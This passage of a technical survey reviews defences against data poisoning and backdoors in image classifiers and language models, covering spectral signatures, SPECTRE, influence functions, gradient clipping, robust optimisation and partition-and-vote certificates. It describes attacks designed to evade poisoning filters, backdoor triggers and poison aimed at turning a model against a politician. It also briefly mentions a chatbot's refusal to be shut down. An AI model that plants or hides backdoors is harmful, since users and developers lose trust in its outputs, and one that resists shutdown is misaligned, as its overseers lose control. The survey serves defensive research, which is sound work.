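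They give two examples using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the cat photos without changing any labels. The trained network then tended to see a cat whenever they added a hat to another image. Every altered photo still showed a cat, and cats in hats are rare but possible, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. In the second, they used an ordinary network trained on unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a photo could make the network classify it as "tennis ball", which is a backdoor by most definitions even though no attacker put it there.

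*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that adversarial training only partly reduces these natural backdoors. In one network trained to resist quite large changes, a natural trigger still worked 60% of the time.

Chan and colleagues made a similar argument about outliers. Both arguments imply that every detector needs an assumption that can fail, but not that detection is hopeless. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes.

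| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's internal representations | An attacker who knows the defence designs poison that mixes with the clean examples |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The attacker uses a larger but natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Training on the poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples | The poisoned examples have correct labels, so they do help |
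| Features found in more examples than the attacker can alter are enough for good accuracy | Good accuracy also depends on rare features |

The last assumption supports some of the certificates covered in a later section.

### Spectral signatures

Manoj and Blum give a theoretical reason to look for poisoned examples anyway. If the defender knows which triggers are possible and at most a sixth of the data is poisoned, any method that learns a backdoor-free classifier can also be used to filter out enough of the poison, and vice versa. Their proof addresses only how much data is needed, so either method might take an impractical amount of computation.

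SEVER and similar filters, the obvious candidates for detecting backdoors, were designed to protect average accuracy. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tested several such methods in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* and found that they did not reliably detect backdoored images. SEVER, for instance, has trouble detecting poisoned data that the model already fits well.

Tran and colleagues instead applied the filter to the network's representations, the lists of numbers that an intermediate layer computes for each image. A network that has learned the trigger has to register its presence somewhere, even when it makes no error. Their method has four steps:

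1. Train a network on the poisoned data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all the training images with that label.
3. Use the filter to score each image along the direction in which these vary most.
4. Delete the highest scorers, about one and a half times as many as the expected number of poisoned images, and train a new network on the rest.

They prove that this separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data if the two groups' average representations are at least

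$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{6}{\varepsilon}}$$

apart, where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance within each group in any direction and $\varepsilon$ is the poison's share of the examples with that label. At 5%, the required distance is 11 standard deviations. At 0.00016%, it is about 1,900. For a fixed distance from the clean data, rare poison is harder to find, because it adds little to the variance. Sorting by label helps the defender here, since 250 poisoned images are 0.5% of CIFAR10 but about 5% of a single label.

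The method worked well on CIFAR10. With 250 poisoned images of planes labelled as birds in the training data, the network misclassified 74.2% of triggered planes. The filter missed 57 of the 250, too few to plant the backdoor, and the retrained network misclassified 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs. It also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single label, which made the clean data more varied. It failed when run on the images themselves, so it depends on the network to make the trigger stand out.

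### SPECTRE

The direction in which the representations vary most doesn't always separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Suppose the clean representations have a standard deviation of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and lie 20 away from the rest in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 20, but this is still far below the 10,000 in the first, so spectral signatures would check the first direction instead of the second.

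*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by first rescaling the data so that the *clean* examples have variance 1 in every direction. In the example above, the second direction then has a variance of about 20 and the first about 1. The rescaling requires the covariance of the clean data, which can't be measured directly, so *SPECTRE* estimates it with a robust method developed by Diakonikolas and colleagues. Using the covariance of all the data instead would give every direction a variance of exactly 1 and hide the poison. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the full method removed 123, but a version that used the covariance of all the data removed only 37.

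The comparison on CIFAR10 covered two attacks. The first used a single-pixel trigger. The second divided the poisoned images among three different pixels and used all three together after training. The table shows how often each attack still worked after the defence.

| Trigger in training | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
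| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| One of three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| One of three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

When the attack used 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the spectral signatures defence made it stronger by deleting clean images and leaving the poisoned ones. The defence did much better against 250 poisoned images in earlier experiments by Tran and colleagues, so its success seems to depend on the particular trigger and classes.

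These are the best results robust statistics has achieved against backdoors, but they rest on stronger assumptions than the median or SEVER. The theorem behind the covariance estimate assumes that clean data follow a normal distribution and requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, so $d^2$ alone is about 17 million, but each label had only 5,000 images. Hayase and colleagues therefore kept only the $k$ directions in which the representations varied most. If $k$ is too small, they may discard the direction in which the poison lies, and if it is too large, the clean data are no longer regular enough for the estimate to work. With $k$ fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in at least one experiment. When a rule chose $k$ separately for each dataset, SPECTRE removed at least 87.1% every time.

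### Where detection fails

Khaddaj and colleagues later retested both methods on CIFAR10 with a smaller network. In one attack, mislabelled poison made up 1.5% of the training set, and the undefended network classified 86.6% of clean images correctly but only 19.9% of triggered ones. Spectral signatures raised accuracy on triggered images to 31.0%, and SPECTRE raised it to 20.2%. Spectral signatures did much better against some attacks that used correctly labelled poison, in one case raising accuracy on triggered images from 41.9% to 85.6%.

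SPECTRE may have done poorly because there was too much poison. A share of 1.5% is 750 images, whereas the attacks in the table above used at most 500. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also found that SPECTRE works less well with larger amounts of poison, and combined it with a filter that compares the model's predictions. Spectral signatures can instead fail because there is too little poison.

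How well a defence works also depends on its settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that read computer code, where the trigger can be a few lines that never run. In two thirds of the attack scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one scenario with 5% poison, the attack succeeded every time under the usual settings, but only 4.3% of the time under better ones. No settings were best for every attack. The share of poison removed only weakly predicted whether the backdoor survived, and measuring its survival directly requires the trigger, which a real defender doesn't have. Le and colleagues propose another measure that tracks the attack's success more closely.

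They also point out that the original method requires an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, which defenders rarely know, and instead delete a fixed 10% or 15% of the data. That might be acceptable for a fine-tuning set, but it is a lot to delete from a pretraining corpus to remove a few hundred documents.

Researchers still use the method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data, and relies on the same assumption, that poisoned examples resemble each other more than they resemble clean ones.

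### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is harder for an attacker to violate because it is tied to the attack's success. They define a feature's strength as the amount by which the model's output on examples with the feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. If $g(k)$ is the average output after training on $k$ examples with the feature, its strength is

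$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

A backdoor has to take the model from no response to a reliable one within a small number of examples, so $s(k)$ must be large for some $k$. Their method assumes that no equally common feature is stronger than the backdoor. They argue that any such feature would itself make a better trigger.

In eight attacks on CIFAR10, deleting the examples with the strongest feature brought accuracy on triggered images to at least 83.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The assumption failed at first in one attack, where the poison was 5% of the data. Half the dataset already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets of the data fixed this, but that change came after checking the scores against the true list of poisoned examples, which a defender wouldn't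 have.

To estimate feature strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, each on a random part of the data. A frontier lab can't do that with its main model and would need an approximation that takes far less compute. The method can also delete useful data. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that one more photo of a rare dog breed can quickly improve accuracy on that breed. In a dataset without any poison, a genuine feature like that could be the strongest one, and the method would remove the examples that contain it.

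## Do the assumptions hold for large networks trained on web text?

Robust statistics requires the clean data to stay much the same when a few points are removed. DRO requires a sensible measure of distance between documents and a way to find the worst distribution within a given radius. All of these requirements are hard to meet with web text and large networks.

### Rare text is often genuine

SEVER and similar filters rely on the stability condition, which limits how much clean gradients can change when a small share of the examples is missing. This condition is harder to meet when the gradient distribution has heavier tails. For normal data with mean 0, the most extreme 1% of values account for about 8% of the average squared value. If the probability of exceeding $x$ falls like $x^{-2.5}$, the largest 1% account for 40%. If it falls like $x^{-2}$ or more slowly, the variance is infinite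 and no such filter has a guarantee.

Language models seem to have heavy tails of this kind. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) estimated how strongly individual training sequences affected particular outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The upper tail of these scores roughly followed a power law. This is indirect evidence, because the scores are calculated from gradients but are not gradients themselves. It makes SPECTRE's assumption that clean data is normally distributed look implausible for text. SEVER only needs bounded variance, which a power law with an exponent above 2 would satisfy.

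The tail also contains much of what people want a model to know. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) searched 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text for 7,731 facts from a standard test, such as the capital of a country. The two names in a fact appeared together at least ten times for only 601 of the facts.

They then trained one small model on all the text and a second without the sentences supporting the facts the first had learned. The first got about 113 of the 601 facts right. The second failed on 52 of those but got about 30 right that the first had missed, so overall accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the multiple-choice test, since deleting Warsaw also removes a tempting wrong answer to questions about other capitals. A developer who checked only the average score would have seen less than half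 of the loss.

Grammatical accuracy also fell. Some words, such as "anymore", normally need a negation. When the larger model was trained without sentences that showed this pattern, its accuracy on the pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

An outlier filter could delete nearly all the text in a small language. Suppose a language makes up 0.01% of a corpus and the model predicts it badly. Trimming the 0.1% of documents with the highest loss could remove all of it, along with nine other languages of the same size.

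### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Filters also rely on the assumption that poison looks unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this with five common filters for linear classifiers. Each filter deleted the most unusual 5% of each class before training. Each used a different measure of how unusual an example was: its distance from the centre of its class, its distance from that centre along the line joining the two classes, its distance from its nearest neighbours, its loss, and how badly the main directions of variation in the data described it.

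These filters stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried. They then designed attacks to evade the filters. They placed the poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal. For common two-class linear models and a fixed, convex permitted region, they prove that this does not weaken the attack, because copies of two distinct examples can do whatever a more varied set could. They also searched for harmful examples only among those the filters would accept.

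Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a spam classifier trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, whichever of the five data filters the defender used. The same proportion of poison raised the error from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, and from 7.5% to at least 13.7% for a classifier of handwritten digits, which was tested against two of the filters.

The attacker in these experiments knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Without the test data, the strongest attack on the spam filter was only a little weaker, causing 19.0% error instead of 23.7%. The attacks were less effective on the two image tasks for which Steinhardt and colleagues had computed reassuring certificates, which counts in favour of certificates. SEVER, which was not among the five filters, did better on the same emails when Diakonikolas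 and colleagues tested it with as much poison.

For several linear models, Wasserstein DRO amounts to a penalty on the size of the weights, but Koh and colleagues report that strengthening such a penalty can make a classifier more vulnerable to poisoning, because it becomes less able to fit the poisoned examples. Presumably a flexible model can fit them as exceptions, while a constrained one has to change its general rule to accommodate them.

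### Influence functions for neural networks

If poison can't be recognised by its appearance, a defender might look for its effects instead. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted Hampel's influence function for this. They asked how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ had slightly more weight. The answer is

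$$I(z, z') = -\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z),$$

where $\hat\theta$ holds the trained parameters and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient on $z$ gives the direction in which that example pulls the parameters. The Hessian measures how steeply the training loss curves in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse gives how far the parameters move before the pull of the other examples balances that of $z$. The gradient on $z'$ then converts this movement into a change in the test loss.

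For the numbers 1 to 9 with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient at the mean is $5 - x$. The estimate therefore moves at rate $x - 5$ as the weight on $x$ increases, which is the influence function of the mean. Removing the 9 changes its weight by $-1/9$, so the formula predicts a change of $-0.44$, while the true change is $-0.5$.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other examples' "resistance", which gives another way to understand why backdoors need so little poison. If no clean text contains the trigger, the clean loss barely curves in the direction the parameters must move to learn it, so a few poisoned documents can move them far.

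The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and training reached its exact minimum. Koh and Liang found that under those conditions the formula closely predicted the effect of deleting an example and retraining a linear digit classifier. Neural networks meet neither condition. Their loss can be flat in some directions, so that $H$ has no inverse, or curve downwards, so that the formula points the wrong way. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction.

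*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the formula's ranking of training examples with the ranking obtained by retraining. For a tiny network that classified flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training penalised large weights and 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also lower in deeper networks. On ImageNet, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy, so there may be no precise answer for the formula to estimate.

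Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a more favourable interpretation. They found that the scores are much better estimates of a different quantity, the result of a small adjustment to the trained parameters. This adjustment puts a little weight on $z$ and penalises any change in the parameters or in the outputs on other training examples.

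A defender therefore learns from a score whether giving a document slightly more weight would strengthen the bad behaviour, but wants to know whether the behaviour would exist without that document. A poisoned document probably scores high on either measure, but the difference matters when there is more poison than the attacker needed. If 250 documents are enough and the corpus contains 500, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing.

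The Hessian is also enormous, with 16 billion billion entries for a model with 4 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with much smaller matrices for each layer, which let them work with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They considered only some of the layers and could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They also leave open whether the small adjustment captures what happens during training, and expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network.

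### Do the scores find poisoned examples?

Tests on language models have given very uneven results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on data in which about 5% of the examples planted a backdoor. They scored each method's ranking of the examples by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.05 for a random one. Influence functions scored between 0.04 and 0.06, no better than chance. A method that compared the models' internal representations and the gradients of those representations scored 1.00 on all three models.

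In a later experiment, largely the same group found that part of the problem is choosing what to measure. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions. The model had a backdoor that made it choose a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a particular context. They ranked the training data by its estimated effect on the whole response, and then on the model's score for the answer itself.

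| Method | Effect on whole response | Effect on answer score |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| GradSim | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Random ranking | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The response included both an explanation and an answer, so averaging over all its tokens probably diluted the effect of the poison. TracIn, which adds up the similarity of gradients at several points during training and needs no Hessian, did far better than the other methods. Removing the 10% of examples with the highest TracIn answer scores cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little effect on clean accuracy.

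That result is impressive, but it depends on already having prompts that trigger the backdoor. A defender who has them knows that there is a problem and what the trigger is. Without them, there is no test example to put into the formula. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) instead averages influence over 1,000 clean documents to shortlist poisoned examples for a summarisation model. This can work if the poison changes ordinary summaries, but a backdoor that does not affect summaries of clean documents may not stand out.

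Filtering data with even a useful ranking may leave much of the poison in place. *f-INE* (2025) reports that its method placed just over 60% of the instructions designed to turn a model against Joe Biden in the top 20% of the ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. Deleting that top 20% would still have left more than a third of the poison.

The experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues is the closest test of these scores in pretraining, though it contained no poison. They measured how often the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the grammatical pattern or fact being tested. The best result for each grammatical pattern ranged from 30% to 86%, and for facts it was at most 35%. In one test, about two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, so the scores were not meaningless. However, an ordinary keyword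 search found one of the grammatical patterns every time, compared with 30% for influence functions.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting data. These estimates therefore seem useful for investigating a known backdoor in fine-tuning data, but they are much less convincing as a way to screen a corpus for unknown ones.

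### Clipping gradients

Gradient clipping is a simpler way to limit influence, and developers of language models already use one form of it. If a gradient $g$ is longer than a threshold $c$, clipping shortens it to length $c$ without changing its direction:

$$\mathrm{clip}(g) = g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

Developers usually average the gradients in a batch and then clip the average, mainly to keep training stable. Clipping limits the length of each step, but not how much of the step comes from a single example. If 999 clean gradients have length 1 and point east, and one poisoned gradient has length 10,000 and points north, their average is about 1 east and 10 north. Clipped to length 1, the average becomes about 0.1 east and 0.995 north, so the step is almost entirely in the direction of the poisoned gradient.

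Clipping each gradient before averaging gives 0.999 east and 0.001 north. Each example can then contribute at most $c/B$ to the average, where $c$ is the clipping threshold and $B$ is the batch size. This bound on influence is similar to the one in Huber's loss, and differentially private training also uses it.

The bound from clipping loosens as the dimension grows. If gradients vary by $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions, a typical gradient has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and a threshold much lower than this would shorten almost every clean gradient. With a threshold of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, a share $\varepsilon$ of poisoned examples whose gradients all point the same way can still shift the average by $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which grows with dimension as the error of the coordinatewise median does. Adam then rescales each coordinate of the average, which can enlarge a small shift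 in coordinates where gradients are usually close to zero.

Poisoned gradients also don't have to be long. In the 2026 experiment on science questions, ranking examples by gradient length was hardly better than chance at finding poison, scoring 0.115 when chance would score 0.105. Those gradients came from an already trained model, and the poison might have stood out more at the start of training. But a length threshold high enough not to affect ordinary examples would probably have missed most of this poison.

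Over one pass through a corpus with $N$ poisoned documents, clipping each document's gradient limits the total distance they can directly move the model's parameters to $\eta c N/B$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For 250 poisoned documents and batches of 1,000, that is a quarter of the longest possible single step. Nobody has shown that this is too little to plant a backdoor, and the limit doesn't include how a small early change to the parameters affects later steps.

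### Which documents are close together?

A Wasserstein ball needs a distance between examples. Difference in pixel colour is a reasonable choice for images, because small differences rarely change what a picture shows, but text has no obvious equivalent.

Counting edited words is simple, but it treats harmless and harmful changes alike. Sindlinger and colleagues tested their models on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", or a sentence that places Paris in France and one that places it in Germany. Some of their pairs differ only in a very common word. Keyword searches normally ignore such words, so they could not tell the correct sentence from the incorrect one.

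This causes trouble for the worst-case objective. If the adversary may replace the next token with any token in a vocabulary of size $V$, it will choose the one that the model considers least likely. That token has a probability of at most $1/V$, so the loss on it is at least

$$\log V,$$

or 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000. Only a model that considers every token equally likely can keep the loss that low. A small budget for such replacements would make the model slightly less confident everywhere, while a large one would teach it to ignore what it had read. Ruling out replacements that turn a true sentence into a false one would require a distance that already knows which sentences are true.

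Another option is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. Distances between embeddings handle paraphrases better, but they depend on the network that produced them, which may have learned from poisoned text. The right measure of closeness may also change with model size. When Grosse and colleagues traced a chatbot's refusal to be shut down to training sequences, the most influential ones for an 810-million-parameter model shared words with the conversation, while those for the 52-billion-parameter model shared themes such as survival and loneliness. A distance that predicts harm in a small model could therefore fail to predict it in a large one.

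### Who sets the radius?

Kuhn and colleagues call the radius a "tunable size parameter". In the usual theory it allows for sampling error, so it shrinks to zero as data accumulate and DRO becomes ordinary training. But if an attacker controls a constant share of the corpus, the distance between the poisoned and clean distributions stays the same as the corpus grows, so a shrinking ball eventually excludes the clean distribution.

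Developers often choose such settings by testing on held-out data, but here that data comes from the same crawl and contains the same poison. Average performance on it will also tend to favour a small radius, because protection usually lowers accuracy somewhat when there is no attack, as Tao and colleagues found.

Calculating the radius from theory is no easier, because the sampling error in Farokhi's bound shrinks very slowly when each example has many values. If each document is an embedding of 1,000 values, halving that error takes $2^{1000}$ times as much text. In practice the developer has to guess the radius, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that guess is.

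### An approximate worst case

Suppose that the distance and radius are right. The developer still has to find the worst distribution in the ball, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as an optimisation problem over infinitely many variables. Adversarial training settles for a short search near each training example, which may miss the worst case, so

$$\text{loss found} \le \text{true worst case} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{clean risk} \le \text{true worst case}.$$

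These two inequalities do not imply that clean risk is below the loss the search finds. If the search finds a loss of 0.6 and the true worst case is 0.9, clean risk could be 0.8. Training may still make the model more robust, as it did for Tao and colleagues, but the loss found is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on clean risk.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi gave conditions in 2018 under which the search can succeed. They replace the limit on distance with a price $\gamma$ for moving an example. If the ball limits the average of half the squared distance to $\rho$, then for any $\gamma \ge 0$ the worst-case loss is at most

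$$\gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_z\Big\{\ell(\theta; z) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

The conditions concern the maximum inside the sum. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the example changes at a rate of at most $L$. If $\gamma$ is greater than $L$, the penalty curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so the expression has a single peak. Gradient ascent leads to that peak, even though the loss is not convex in the network's parameters.

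The developer can also bound the error from stopping early. If the remaining gradient has length $r$, the search has missed the maximum by at most

$$\frac{r^2}{2(\gamma - L)}.$$

With $L = 5$, $\gamma = 6$ and $r = 0.1$, that is 0.005. The developer can add this to the bound, so the guarantee can still hold when the search is approximate.

This works only for small moves. When $L$ is large, $\gamma$ must be larger still, and the term $\gamma\rho$ makes the bound too loose to be useful unless $\rho$ is small. The loss must also be smooth, which rules out some common network components, and someone must find a valid $L$ for the whole network. Text is harder still because words are discrete. A developer could move word embeddings continuously, but most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any words, and a wholly new document is not a small move.

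### Computing costs

The table measures computation in units of one ordinary pretraining run, which is usually a single pass through most of the corpus. The figures are rough counts, except the one for DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues measured.

| Method | Total cost, with ordinary pretraining as 1 |
|---|---|
| Clipping the batch gradient | about 1 |
| Reweighting examples by loss | about 1 |
| DoReMi's domain weights | about 1.1 |
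| Clipping each example's gradient | between 1 and 2 |
| Influence scores for every document | about 3 |
| SEVER, one round of filtering | at least 3 |
| Search with ten gradient steps per example | about 11 |

Influence scores need one pass to train the model, one to estimate the curvature and one to compute each document's gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided most of this computation by sampling about five million sentences, and Grosse and colleagues shared the last pass among dozens of test examples. Sampling makes sense for studying how a model generalises, but searching 1% of a corpus would find, on average, only two or three of 250 poisoned documents.

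SEVER has to train the model, compute a gradient for every example, and train again. Each further round adds at least two more passes over the data. The gradients are too large to store. For 100 million documents and 4 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, they would fill 800 petabytes. A developer could compress them or recompute them as needed, but compression may lose the direction in which the poison lies.

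The search in the last row requires ten extra gradients per training example, which is consistent with the slowdown that Bennouna and colleagues measured. A lab with eleven times the computation available would probably rather train a larger model.

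## Certificates that count altered examples

A poisoning certificate is a proof that changing at most $k$ training examples cannot alter a given output. Its perturbation set contains every dataset that an attacker could produce by inserting or deleting at most $k$ examples, whatever text they contain. Planning for the worst dataset in this set follows distributionally robust optimization (DRO), but the usual defence comes from robust statistics. The developer trains many separate models and takes a majority vote of their outputs, which has a breakdown point of about 1/2, like the median.

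Such a certificate doesn't require a measure of distance between documents, assumptions about clean gradients or a search for the worst case, but the developer still has to choose $k$.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the standard version for classifiers:

1. Assign each training example to one of $S$ shards with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example's content into a number.
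2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Give each new input to all $S$ models and return the most common answer.

The hash makes an example's shard depend only on that example's content. If the developer assigned examples to shards by their position in a list, adding one document at the top could move every later document to a different shard. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seed, so that each model depends only on the contents of its shard.

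Inserting or deleting one example then affects one model. At worst, that model's vote switches from the leading answer to the runner-up. If the leading answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, then after $k$ changes the lead is still at least

$$(V_1 - k) - (V_2 + k) = V_1 - V_2 - 2k.$$

A gap of $V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1$ votes certifies the answer against $k$ changes. For example, if 11 models vote 8 to 3, the gap is 5 and the certificate covers two changes, which could at most narrow the vote to 6 to 5, while a third could reverse it. Editing an example counts as two changes because the edited version may belong in a different shard.

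The certificate applies to one input at a time, which helps with backdoors. Suppose an attacker inserted at most $k$ documents, and the vote on a prompt containing the trigger has a gap of at least $2k+1$. The clean dataset is within $k$ changes of the poisoned one, so the vote gives the same answer as it would have after training on clean data. Unlike a bound on clean risk, this guarantee holds however rare the trigger is in clean data.

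This does not quite prove that the trigger has no effect, because a strange string may also change an unpoisoned model's output. Ruling out any such effect requires a certificate that also covers changes to the prompt. Rose and Oprea's certificate does, but it covers only attacks that replace training examples, not attacks that insert them.

The drawback of the vote is that each model trains on little data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR10 and MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The last column is the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

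| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on 20 images each can still give the right answer by vote, even when some of them are wrong. Photos are harder, and on CIFAR10 more shards reduced the number of certified changes because the models became too inaccurate for their votes to agree. The best result was nine changes, only 0.018% of the training set.

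Levine and Feizi got much better results against an attacker who can change only labels. Because this attacker can't alter the images, all the models could share visual features learned from the images without their labels, so splitting the data reduced accuracy much less. With 1,000 shards, the vote was right on 89.0% of CIFAR10 images, and half of the images had a correct answer certified against 392 label changes.

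### How much poison any defence could tolerate

A cleverer method might get more robustness out of the same data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit. If even the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an input right, then with a training set of $N$ examples no defence can tolerate more than the order of

$$\frac{N}{n}$$

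poisoned ones. Intuitively, beyond that dose a random sample of $n$ examples is likely to contain some poison, so the learner can no longer count on a clean sample large enough to learn from.

The general argument uses total variation distance. If two possible clean distributions call for different answers and lie a distance $t$ apart, a learner needs at least on the order of $1/t$ clean examples to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by altering about $tN$ of the $N$ examples. For instance, if the distributions differ in one example per thousand, the learner needs on the order of a thousand examples, and the attacker has to alter about a thousand examples in a dataset of a million.

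Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simple problems, but not in general. In one of the three, each class follows a normal distribution, and in another, a learner can succeed only by memorising each input separately. If the conjecture holds in general, partition-and-vote is close to optimal, because it can divide the data into $N/n$ shards of size $n$, each just large enough to train an accurate model, and the vote tolerates a number of changes proportional to $N/n$.

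The remaining way to improve the defence is to have each model learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training each model on more varied distortions of its images. At similar accuracy, the number of changes they could certify robustness against roughly doubled on CIFAR10 and more than tripled on a dataset of German traffic signs.

For a language model, the conjecture would make rare facts very hard to protect. If a fact appears in ten of 100 million documents, a learner has to read about 10 million to see it once, so $N/n$ is about ten and no defence could tolerate many more than ten poisoned documents. Backdoors should be easier to defend against, because the right response to an unknown trigger is usually to ignore it, and a model can learn how to answer the rest of the prompt from ordinary text.

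### Certificates for generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the vote to language models, which produce a sequence of tokens instead of a single label. The models vote on each token in turn, and all of them continue from the winner. If every vote has a gap of at least $2k+1$, then $k$ changes can't alter the first token, so the second vote starts from the same text, and the same argument applies to each later token. The smallest gap in a passage therefore determines how many changes its certificate covers.

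Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stable outputs, which poison can't change at all, from valid outputs, which poison can't turn into a particular harmful output. A changed greeting in a message about a bank transfer breaks stability but harms nobody, whereas a changed account number could be a serious problem.

Validity is easier to certify than stability, because an attacker who wants one particular token has to make it beat every other candidate. Suppose 19 models give 10 votes to one token, 9 to another and none to the harmful one. Changing one vote could put the second token ahead, so the output is not certified as stable against even one change. Making the harmful token win takes seven changed votes, because with six the other two tokens would still share 13, and one of them would have at least seven.

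The largest experiment tested agents that choose which external tool to call. The researchers split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. Any call other than the original one counted as harmful. The median certified radius was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, and the ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, so the median covers only about half as many edits as additions.

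A radius of 249 is almost the maximum for 500 shards, so the models must have been nearly unanimous on the median request. But a third of the calls were wrong, and a certificate can apply to a wrong answer as well as a right one. The models probably agreed so often partly because they all started from the same pretrained model. The certificate does not cover that model's training data, and if someone had poisoned that data, all 500 votes could be wrong.

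Answering a request took 150 seconds on one GPU, against 0.3 seconds for a single model, because the GPU ran the 500 models in turn. Running them in parallel on enough GPUs would cut this to 0.3 seconds but cost much more. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share most of the computation. This made answers about six times faster but lowered the median radius to 163 and the accuracy to 54%.

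Results for preference training were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of preferred and rejected replies into 20 shards and tested three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. A plain vote among 20 models can certify at most nine changes. Ghitu and Wicker also tried the method from *Run-Off Election* (2023), which adds a second round between the two leading answers. The table gives the range across the three models.

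| Measure | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token certified stable, plain vote | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| First token certified stable, run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Average length certified stable, run-off | 8 tokens | 3–5 tokens | about 1 token |
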